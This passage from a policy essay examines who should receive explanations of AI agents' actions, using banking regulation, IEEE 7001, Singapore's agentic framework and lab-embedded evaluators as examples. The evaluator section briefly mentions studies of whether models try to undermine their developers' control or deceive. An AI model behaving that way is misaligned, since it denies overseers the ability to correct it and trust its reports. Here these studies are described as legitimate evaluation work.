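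Bank specialists get a much fuller explanation. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. The agencies asked banks to document their models well enough for someone unfamiliar with them to understand how they worked. They also asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers examine its logic and data, monitor its performance, and compare its predictions with what happened. Bank supervisors could then inspect the results.

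The guidance called this "effective challenge" and said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. Validators need a reason to look for problems, the skill to find them, and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. Many of the supervisors who approve agents' actions lack that standing. The guidance also called for banks to validate models they had bought. If the seller withheld details of the model, the bank could rely more on its own tests of how the model's output changed with its inputs.

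Canada will apply this approach explicitly to AI. Guideline E-23, from the federal supervisor of banks and insurers, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers AI and machine-learning methods, including models from outside suppliers. Under the guideline, institutions should match their controls to each model's risk, so a bank would need to give its reviewers more information about a model that sets credit limits than about one that sorts internal emails.

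These rules suit models that have a clear purpose and change at known times. A validator can test a credit model on last year's loans and count the defaults, but a customer-service agent may have no comparable record of right answers. If the bank adds a tool or rewrites the agent's instructions a week after validation, the validator's report may describe a system that no longer exists. A validator could also check the language model and miss an error in the software that supplies it with documents. Validation should therefore cover the whole agent, including its tools and permissions, and important changes should trigger a new review.

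Customers benefit only indirectly, because validation reports are usually internal and supervisors keep most of their findings confidential. Validators can prevent a fault from affecting thousands of applicants, but an applicant still needs the notice to find out if the lender used the wrong income figure.

### Five audiences in one standard

Engineers have tried to specify explanations for several audiences in one standard. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of the transparency standard that IEEE, a professional body for engineers, later issued as IEEE 7001. The draft covers robots and software, including chatbots, and sets separate requirements for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

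Each audience has a transparency scale from 0 (none) to 5 (the highest level the drafters thought achievable). To claim a level, a designer has to show that the system has a particular feature. For a robot's users, level 1 is a manual, level 2 an interactive guide, level 3 a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 one that answers "what would you do if…?" Level 5 is undefined. These levels are not cumulative, so a robot could answer questions without having an interactive guide.

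For accident investigators, each level includes the ones below it. Level 1 requires a recording of the situation around the robot, and level 2 adds a time-stamped log of its inputs, commands and movements. At level 3, the log follows an established standard and includes high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log.

Winfield and colleagues work through the example of a fictional company that wants to sell cleaning robots to hospitals. The right-hand column of this table shows the same exercise for the airline's agent.

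| Audience | What the company specifies for its cleaning robot | What the airline's agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Levels 1 and 2: a manual and an interactive guide | An answer to "why did you just do that?", since manuals cannot cover most of its behaviour |
| General public | Level 2: lights and sounds that show what it is doing, and public information about the data it stores | A notice to anyone it contacts, such as a hotel employee, that an AI is writing |
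| Safety certifiers | Level 3: evidence of testing, and a simulation of the robot | A mock booking system in which certifiers can try different tickets |
| Accident investigators | Level 3: a log that includes high-level decisions | The text the model received before each action, as well as its tool calls |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Level 4: a certified quality system, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and audit trails for all three | A record of who decided to leave the cancellation tool without a fare check |

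The standard requires a justification for each omission, which is one of its best features. The company leaves out the higher levels for users and investigators because its robot has only a few behaviours and does not learn. The airline could not give the same reason, because its agent can take many different paths through a conversation.

The standard defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of a behaviour and meaningful to the person receiving it. Meeting this definition takes more than producing reasons. But it is far easier for a certifier to check that a log contains reasons than to check that those reasons are true.

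Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters disagreed about whether a raw log is enough or whether it needs an explanation, which could introduce its own errors. The drafters also asked whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand its emergent behaviour.

A system can comply with IEEE 7001 by reaching level 1 for a single audience. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want companies to publish the level for each audience. The draft also has no separate audience for professionals who must stop an agent before it acts. A log helps the investigator after a3, and people can ask "why did you just do that?" only after the agent has acted. The closest feature to what these professionals need is "what would you do if…?", which a supervisor could use to test the agent on a standard economy ticket before allowing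 it to serve passengers.

### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is voluntary and written specifically for agents. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its lifecycle, and help users act responsibly.

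It treats customers differently from employees who use agents at work. Customers should learn that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Employees also need training to recognise common failures and keep the skills to do the work themselves. The organisation should decide which actions need a person's approval, such as payments or irreversible steps.

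If the airline had followed this advice, it would probably have required approval before any cancellation that left a passenger without a seat. This would address the timing problem that IEEE 7001 leaves open. But the airline would choose its own approval points, and the framework creates no penalty for choosing badly. A passenger could not use the framework to demand the execution record or compensation.

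### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The developers of the most advanced models have begun to explain them to outside specialists who work on site. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it chose specialists over full publication because some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

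EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, but Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

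METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds are missing.

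Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that estimates from the benchmark data ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on METR's assumptions. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check why the team settled on two. METR acknowledged that outsiders have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and an Anthropic co-founder agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

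Formal publication rights are a poor guide to how much the public will see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed an internal report for METR under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. However, the review relied on a single document, and a company may want to remove more when evaluators have seen more of its secrets.

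OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The published terms for two of them show what such access involves.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
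| Main limits on publication | OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed; what staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI can ask for non-public information to be removed; no results about models used only inside the company |
| What the assessor can disclose anyway | How redactions or a refusal to confirm affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

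Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can read raw reasoning traces, but OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests. The public will not learn what Transluce finds in internal models, even though these may be more capable than the released ones. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has a formal oversight role.

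Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), calls its right to explain the limits of its work essential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangements do not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators. He also thinks that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

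These evaluators have more expertise and much better access than almost anyone else who receives an explanation of an AI system, but they lack authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but examiners can legally demand a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to change. METR depends on the company's consent and can only report what it finds. It is, however, freer to disclose its findings than an examiner, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if companies give them no weight in decisions. Anthropic plans to propose by mid-December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

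Letting a few experts judge evidence that nobody else can see is also dangerous. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might escape human control, and that they cannot develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a published requirement, but evaluators have no such requirement for a model's willingness to deceive. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence to work out what the requirement should be.

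Embedded evaluation also covers only some of the causes of an agent's failures. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, warns that evaluators who test only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, EconoTimes reports. An evaluator at the developer might find the model's weakness with rules, but no evaluator is examining the airline's fare policy or its unchecked cancellation tool.

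## Dividing transparency duties among developers, deployers, professionals and users

Rules in medicine and banking mostly give the detailed explanation to a trained person and a shorter one to the patient or borrower. Lawmakers could divide the duties for AI agents in the same way. The argument for doing so is:

1. A duty to explain has value only if the person who receives the explanation can understand it and act on it.
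2. Lay users of agents often can do neither.
3. Some professionals can do both.
4. The detailed duty should therefore run to those professionals, while users get notice that they are dealing with an agent, a statement of its limits, and recourse when it goes wrong.

The professional might be an employee who reviews the agent's actions, an outside auditor or a regulator's investigator.

### Does the recipient have to be able to act?

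According to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), society expects a person to explain a decision when three conditions are met: the decision affected someone else, there is some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is reason to suspect an error. A gambler who wins at roulette owes the casino no explanation, because the casino has no remedy and could learn nothing useful from the gambler's reasons.

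This supports the idea that an explanation nobody can use isn't worth providing. But the airline passenger meets all three conditions. They lost a flight, may have a claim, and had reason to suspect an error because their booking was cancelled when they had asked the agent to move it.

An explanation can do good even if its recipient does not understand it, because having to explain can make the explainer more careful. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, partly because they are more likely to make mistakes. An airline manager who had to sign a letter of explanation to every passenger whose booking an AI agent cancelled might soon notice that many of the letters cited the same fare rule.

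A recipient can also pass the explanation to someone else. *The Right to Explanation* describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. The paper points out that most applicants do not have a father who is a lawyer. The premise would be more accurate if it required only that the explanation can reach someone able to act on it, directly or through the person it concerns.

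### Can lay users neither understand nor act?

Lay users would struggle to understand an execution record or a developer's technical documents. Developers publish reports about their models, called system cards, but in the survey by Smith and colleagues only 29% of end-users had heard of or used them, compared with 73% of people who build AI systems. End-users who knew about the cards also found them less useful than builders did.

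The same survey asked participants to pick three kinds of information that would help them in a given situation. A statement of what the system should not be used for was chosen by 12% of end-users for a low-stakes question and 44% for a health question. Sources and plain explanations were popular in both cases. These stated preferences fit the proposal to tell users about an agent's limits, but they do not show that the information would help people avoid mistakes.

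They fit less well with the idea that users need only notice, limits and recourse, because people also wanted reasons. A short reason can be enough to act on. The passenger could not have found the error in s1 but knew they had never agreed to give up the Thursday flight.

A professional sometimes needs information that only the lay person has. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) assessed an AI recruitment tool that a municipality planned to use, and imagined a rejected candidate appealing. The candidate knows how the interview went but wrongly assumes that the AI judged the answers as a whole, when it scored each one separately. The appeals assessor sees every answer and score and notices that competent answers received low marks. But the assessor cannot tell whether the AI or an outside human scorer gave those marks, because the tool does not disclose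 when it uses human scorers. Each person has only part of the evidence, which is not enough to settle the appeal.

### Can professionals do better?

Professionals do better only if they have the competence, understanding, access, authority and time to act. Ankolekar (2026) notes that clinicians usually receive an AI's recommendation and a confidence score without its reasoning, so they may have to explain a decision to a patient that they do not fully understand. An explanation from such a professional is no better than one given directly to the patient.

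How an organisation uses a system can also prevent professionals from overseeing it. Brännström and colleagues compared three planned ways of using the recruitment tool, relying on their own judgement rather than measurements of a system in use. In the most automated, the AI's ranking alone would decide who got an interview with a person. The recruiter could no longer check that candidates ranked too low for an interview had been treated consistently, and the hiring manager could not reasonably take responsibility for rejecting them. However, automation would make it easier for an appeals assessor to check whether the official procedure had been followed, which was impossible before the tool because staff kept only informal notes.

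The third premise is therefore true only of professionals who have been equipped to do the job. A law that sent explanations to reviewers without giving them time and authority would create moral crumple zones. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) states that a clinician who reviews and endorses an AI's output remains accountable for it. That is fair only if the clinician had a real chance to find the error.

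### Rival views

Vaassen argues that affected people should get explanations because of their autonomy, meaning their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. He imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that chooses candidates for every government job. No person or machine could choose better, applicants can ask for another system to reconsider their case, and the government is accountable for any mistakes. But nobody can tell applicants what GOV-1 selects for. Someone who wants a government job cannot know whether to work for higher grades or join an exchange programme, or how much to give up for either.

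Explaining GOV-1 only to professionals would not solve this problem. Vaassen accepts that outside auditors could help prove bias or support an appeal, but says applicants would still lack information they could act on. His argument is strong for jobs, credit and education, where people prepare for years and often apply more than once. It is weaker for the airline passenger, who did nothing wrong and could learn little from the misread rule beyond phoning the airline next time.

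Vaassen's argument also does not require giving people the full record. Applicants need to know which differences in an application reliably change the result, and a list of the network's internal activations would not show this. Specialists could identify those differences and publish them before anyone applies. The proposal can include this only if it gives affected people more than notice, limits and recourse.

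*The Right to Explanation* bases a similar right on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to make their interests known, follow the rules and challenge mistakes. The right would cover only powerful institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, so an airline with several competitors might be exempt. People would get a general account of the rules and the reasons for them, from the decision-maker or from experts who charge them nothing. These experts would help the person use the explanation, whereas the professionals in the proposal would receive it in the person's place.

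Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject most versions of such a right as unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to achieve its purpose. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare to support a general right. With agents, whether an explanation is needed to reveal an error may depend on whether the error repeats. If the airline's agent mishandled hundreds of standard tickets, statistics could reveal the fault without anyone explaining a single cancellation, but they probably could not if it mishandled only one.

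Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, object to machine explanations for end-users on different grounds. They identify four purposes for which the law asks decision-makers to give reasons:

- to make decisions better and fairer, because people think more carefully when they have to justify themselves
- to help people challenge decisions
- to respect both the decision-maker and the affected person as people who can reason
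- to strengthen the decision-maker's authority

They conclude that machine explanations fail at or are unsuitable for the first three but are very good at the last. Requiring an algorithm to produce explanations does not make its decisions more careful, but a fluent explanation can still make people accept them. The experiment by Palod and colleagues gives some reason for this worry, since participants felt best informed by one-sided arguments from a model that had no information about how the answer was produced.

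The argument has two weaknesses when applied to agents. First, a duty to give reasons could make the people who choose an agent's tools, instructions and permissions more careful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention this possibility but expect the effect to be small. Second, they mostly discuss attribution methods such as SHAP, whose charts a lay person cannot use without a trusted expert to translate them. A sentence stating which fare rule the agent applied needs no translation, although someone still has to check it against the record. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not offer an alternative.

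Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, AI systems should have to explain a decision whenever the law would require a human to explain it. This would stop companies from using AI to avoid explaining their decisions, without making them explain trivial ones. A legally useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the result, and why two similar cases ended differently.

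The human standard is a sensible minimum for agents, but it is hard to apply to them directly. A clerk can usually give reasons months later, even if they are unreliable, but an agent's operator has to decide in advance to store the information. The 2017 paper also assumes that an investigator can change one input slightly and see its effect, which is much harder when one change can alter every later step of a run. Finally, an agent that misreads a rule can repeat the mistake in every conversation, while a clerk's mistake affects only that clerk's customers. This is a reason to hold agents to a higher standard.

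Others would rely mainly on testing and liability. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* cites a study of 20 organisations, most of which used explanation methods internally to help their engineers. It argues that users should not have to judge whether a system works well enough or to force a company to fix it, and calls for independent audits and updated liability rules. In *Algorithmic Explainability*, Babic and Cohen (2023) would rather directly face the trade-offs of opaque systems than rely on the "fool's gold" of explainable AI.

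Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so its reasons do not matter. If the law made airlines pay for every cancellation of a changeable ticket, the passenger would need to prove only what kind of ticket they had and that the airline had cancelled it. This would help the passenger more than any explanation of s1. Strict liability would work less well for a rejected job applicant, who may not be able to show what the right decision was. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that statistics from testing can show how well a system performs overall, but cannot settle who was to blame for a particular decision.

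Liability also gives the airline a reason to investigate, but its engineers still need a good explanation to fix the fault. Professionals should get the detail because they can use it to prevent the next cancellation, while the passenger cares most about compensation. This is a better reason than the claim that lay people cannot understand explanations.

### The airline's duties, person by person

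The table shows how the duties could work in the airline case.

| Who | What they receive | When | In what form | What they must then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Reports of repeated errors and the inputs that led to them | Once the airline confirms a pattern | Test cases without passengers' personal data | Reproduce the error, then fix it or warn other customers |
| Airline | The model's known weaknesses, such as misapplying one rule among several | Before launch and each model update | Documents, access for testing and a named contact | Test the agent on its own fares, make software block forbidden cancellations, and keep full records |
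| Trained reviewer | The ticket type, the fare rule, the agent's plan and what the passenger agreed to | Before the cancellation at a3 | One screen of facts from the booking system, with a link to the record | Approve, correct or refuse the cancellation, and report errors that recur |
| Passenger | Notice of the AI and its limits; a preview of the cancellation; after an error, the reason and how to claim | At the start of the chat, before a3, and promptly after an error | A few plain sentences and a reference number | Say whether the plan is what they want; they do not have to check the fare rule |
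| Regulator | The number of wrongful cancellations, the share that reviewers caught, and records the regulator selects | Regularly, and soon after a serious incident | Standard figures, with full records on request | Test the agent independently and order changes or compensation where necessary |

European law currently requires only part of this for an airline's agent, mainly a notice that the agent is an AI and probably an explanation to the passenger under the GDPR.

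With all these duties in place, the airline would have had several chances to save the passenger's seat. If they all failed, the airline would learn from the passenger's complaint that the reviewer had missed an error, which it might not otherwise have discovered.

Brännström and colleagues offer a way to check such a table by listing, for each role, the questions the person legitimately needs to answer, what the person knows about how the system works, and what the person can see of a particular case. They compare knowledge of the system to a manual, and the view of a case to a set of live gauges. A reviewer who knew the fare rules but could not see the ticket type would have the first but not the second.

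Some recent proposals divide the work similarly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would have developers build tools that make an agent's plans and tool choices understandable to reviewers, and have deployers decide which actions are serious enough to flag to users. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that providers describe what their explanations can and cannot show, so that deployers can use that description to write explanations for affected people. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists six types of explanation. Two of them matter most for the passenger. One gives the reasons for a decision in plain language, and the other identifies who is responsible and whom to ask for a human review.

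### Objections to relying on professionals

The reviewer in the table works for the airline, which may prefer quick approvals to careful ones. Planting known errors among the cases would show whether reviewers catch them, and letting the regulator choose which records to inspect would stop the airline from showing only its best work. Rules against punishing reviewers for justified refusals would also help. These measures would not make the reviewer independent, so the passenger also needs a way to complain to someone outside the airline.

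Companies may refuse to explain because they want to protect trade secrets. Doshi-Velez and colleagues reply that an investigator can often change a system's inputs and observe the results without seeing how it works inside. Vaassen thinks ordinary people would find it hard to prove, request by request, that an explanation would not reveal a secret. This favours using professionals, since an auditor or regulator can examine confidential material under a duty not to disclose it. But a company should not be able to use the auditor's access as an excuse to refuse the passenger a plain reason, since the airline's fare rules and the passenger's ticket type are not secret.

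Explanations also take time and money. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. They also warn that explanation duties could put smaller companies at a disadvantage. If the airline's staff reviewed only cancellations that might leave someone without a seat, the 1,330 hours a year estimated earlier would cost about €40,000 at €30 an hour, or 4 cents for each of a million conversations. Storage, software and training would add to this, and a small company would spread those costs over fewer conversations.

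These duties are harder to divide because no single company controls the whole agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts, who pointed out that one agent may combine a model, tools, memory and other agents from different suppliers. A reviewer may see only the final output, while another company may hold the relevant logs. Jenkins and colleagues call for research into which company controls each decision, what evidence it should keep, and when responsibility passes from one company to another.

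The passenger should not have to wait for that research. The airline chose the agent and sold the ticket, so it could answer to the passenger first and then recover any compensation from a supplier at fault. The airline would need contracts that guarantee access to its suppliers' logs. A large airline could probably negotiate them, but a small hotel using the same model might have to accept the developer's standard terms.

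The most serious objection is that users could lose the power to contest decisions. If only professionals have the details, a passenger who is given a complaints address may not know what to complain about, and has to trust the professionals to notice the error and report it honestly. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need the reasoning behind a decision, as well as information about the system, to contest it.

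The proposal therefore needs two changes. The affected person should always receive a short, faithful reason for the decision, and should be able to have the relevant part of the record sent to an adviser of their choice, such as a lawyer, a consumer organisation or a union. Lawmakers should also leave existing rights in place, including the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. Most of the technical detail would still go to professionals, but the company would no longer choose all of them.

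Sharing records with more people creates a privacy risk, because a log may contain information about other customers. Jenkins and colleagues suggest limiting access by role. The passenger's adviser would need the ticket data, the fare rules and the agent's plan, but not the names of other people who wanted the last seat on Friday.

### When a consumer buys the agent

Now suppose the passenger pays for a personal agent and asks it to move the Thursday booking to Friday. The agent logs in to the airline's website with the passenger's password, misreads the same fare rule and cancels the ticket. Someone else then buys the last Friday seat. The error and the loss are the same as before, but the passenger has no trained reviewer.

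| Task | Airline's agent | Consumer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test the agent on this airline's fares | The airline | Probably nobody, since the agent's provider cannot test every airline's rules |
| Check the cancellation beforehand | A trained reviewer | The consumer, if the agent asks |
| Keep the record | The airline | The agent's provider, or the consumer's own device |
| Answer the complaint | The airline | The provider and the airline may each blame the other |

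The AI Act's duties for deployers don't fill this gap. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* notes that a deployer under the Act is someone who uses a system in a professional capacity. A passenger arranging a holiday is not a deployer, so nobody has the deployer's duties to monitor the agent or appoint a competent overseer. Imposing those duties on the passenger would make little sense.

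American law offers no obvious replacement. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, a developer has no automatic duty to act in an end-user's interests, while a wealth manager or healthcare provider that uses the system for a client does. A professional who reviews an AI's suggestions can act as a learned intermediary, but a consumer who buys an agent directly has no such intermediary. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, assumes one principal and one agent. An AI agent's behaviour depends on a series of companies as well as the user.

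The consumer could even be blamed. According to PYMNTS, lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expect courts to ask whether the company or individual that deployed an agent authorised what it did. The passenger authorised a move to Friday, but the airline received a valid cancellation from the passenger's own account and could reasonably say it had no way of knowing that the passenger did not want to cancel.

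The company that sells the agent is the best candidate for most of the missing duties. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that American product liability law makes manufacturers responsible for testing because they have expertise and resources that consumers lack. The same reasoning applies to agent providers. A provider could make the agent ask before any irreversible step, keep a record that the consumer can download, and pay for losses when the agent exceeds its instructions. But the provider cannot know every airline's rules, and its support staff may understand the record no better than the passenger does.

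### Who could help the consumer?

An ombudsman, an independent official who handles complaints against companies, could give consumers some of the expertise they lack. *Enslaving the Algorithm* warns that individual rights can burden ordinary people too heavily and give them only the illusion of a remedy, and it recommends encouraging agencies that act on users' behalf. An ombudsman with the power to demand records from both the airline and the agent's provider could stop each from simply blaming the other. By comparing complaints, the ombudsman might also find that the same agent had cancelled hundreds of tickets that could have been changed.

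But an ombudsman usually acts after the harm, and only if someone complains. A passenger who believes the agent's claim that the ticket could not be changed has no reason to complain. The ombudsman would also need staff who can investigate agents, and governments already struggle to recruit them.

Certified auditors could test personal agents before they go on sale and periodically afterwards. Consumers might learn from a certificate that an agent asks before cancelling bookings and keeps a usable record. Nannini and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 agents in which fewer than 10% of developers reported an external safety evaluation, so such testing could become much more common. However, auditors paid by providers have a reason to be lenient. A certificate can also go out of date when the provider changes the model or an airline redesigns its website, and the passenger would not learn from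 it what went wrong with this booking.

A second AI system could check each action before the first system takes it, which is faster and cheaper than human review. But it might share the first system's weaknesses, especially if both run on the same model, and if the two disagreed, the consumer would have no good way to tell which was right. False alarms are another problem. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 cancellations are wrongful, and the checker catches 80% of these but also flags 2% of the legitimate ones. Only 16 of its roughly 216 warnings, or about 7%, would be correct, and many people would soon learn to ignore them.

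For the fare rule, a simpler check would be more reliable. The airline's booking system already records whether a ticket can be changed. It could provide this information in a form that any agent can read, and block cancellation of a changeable ticket until the passenger confirms by text message. The message should go directly to the passenger's phone, because an agent that handled it might confirm its own mistake. This would cover only airlines that adopted it and errors that someone had anticipated, so consumers would still need an ombudsman for the rest.
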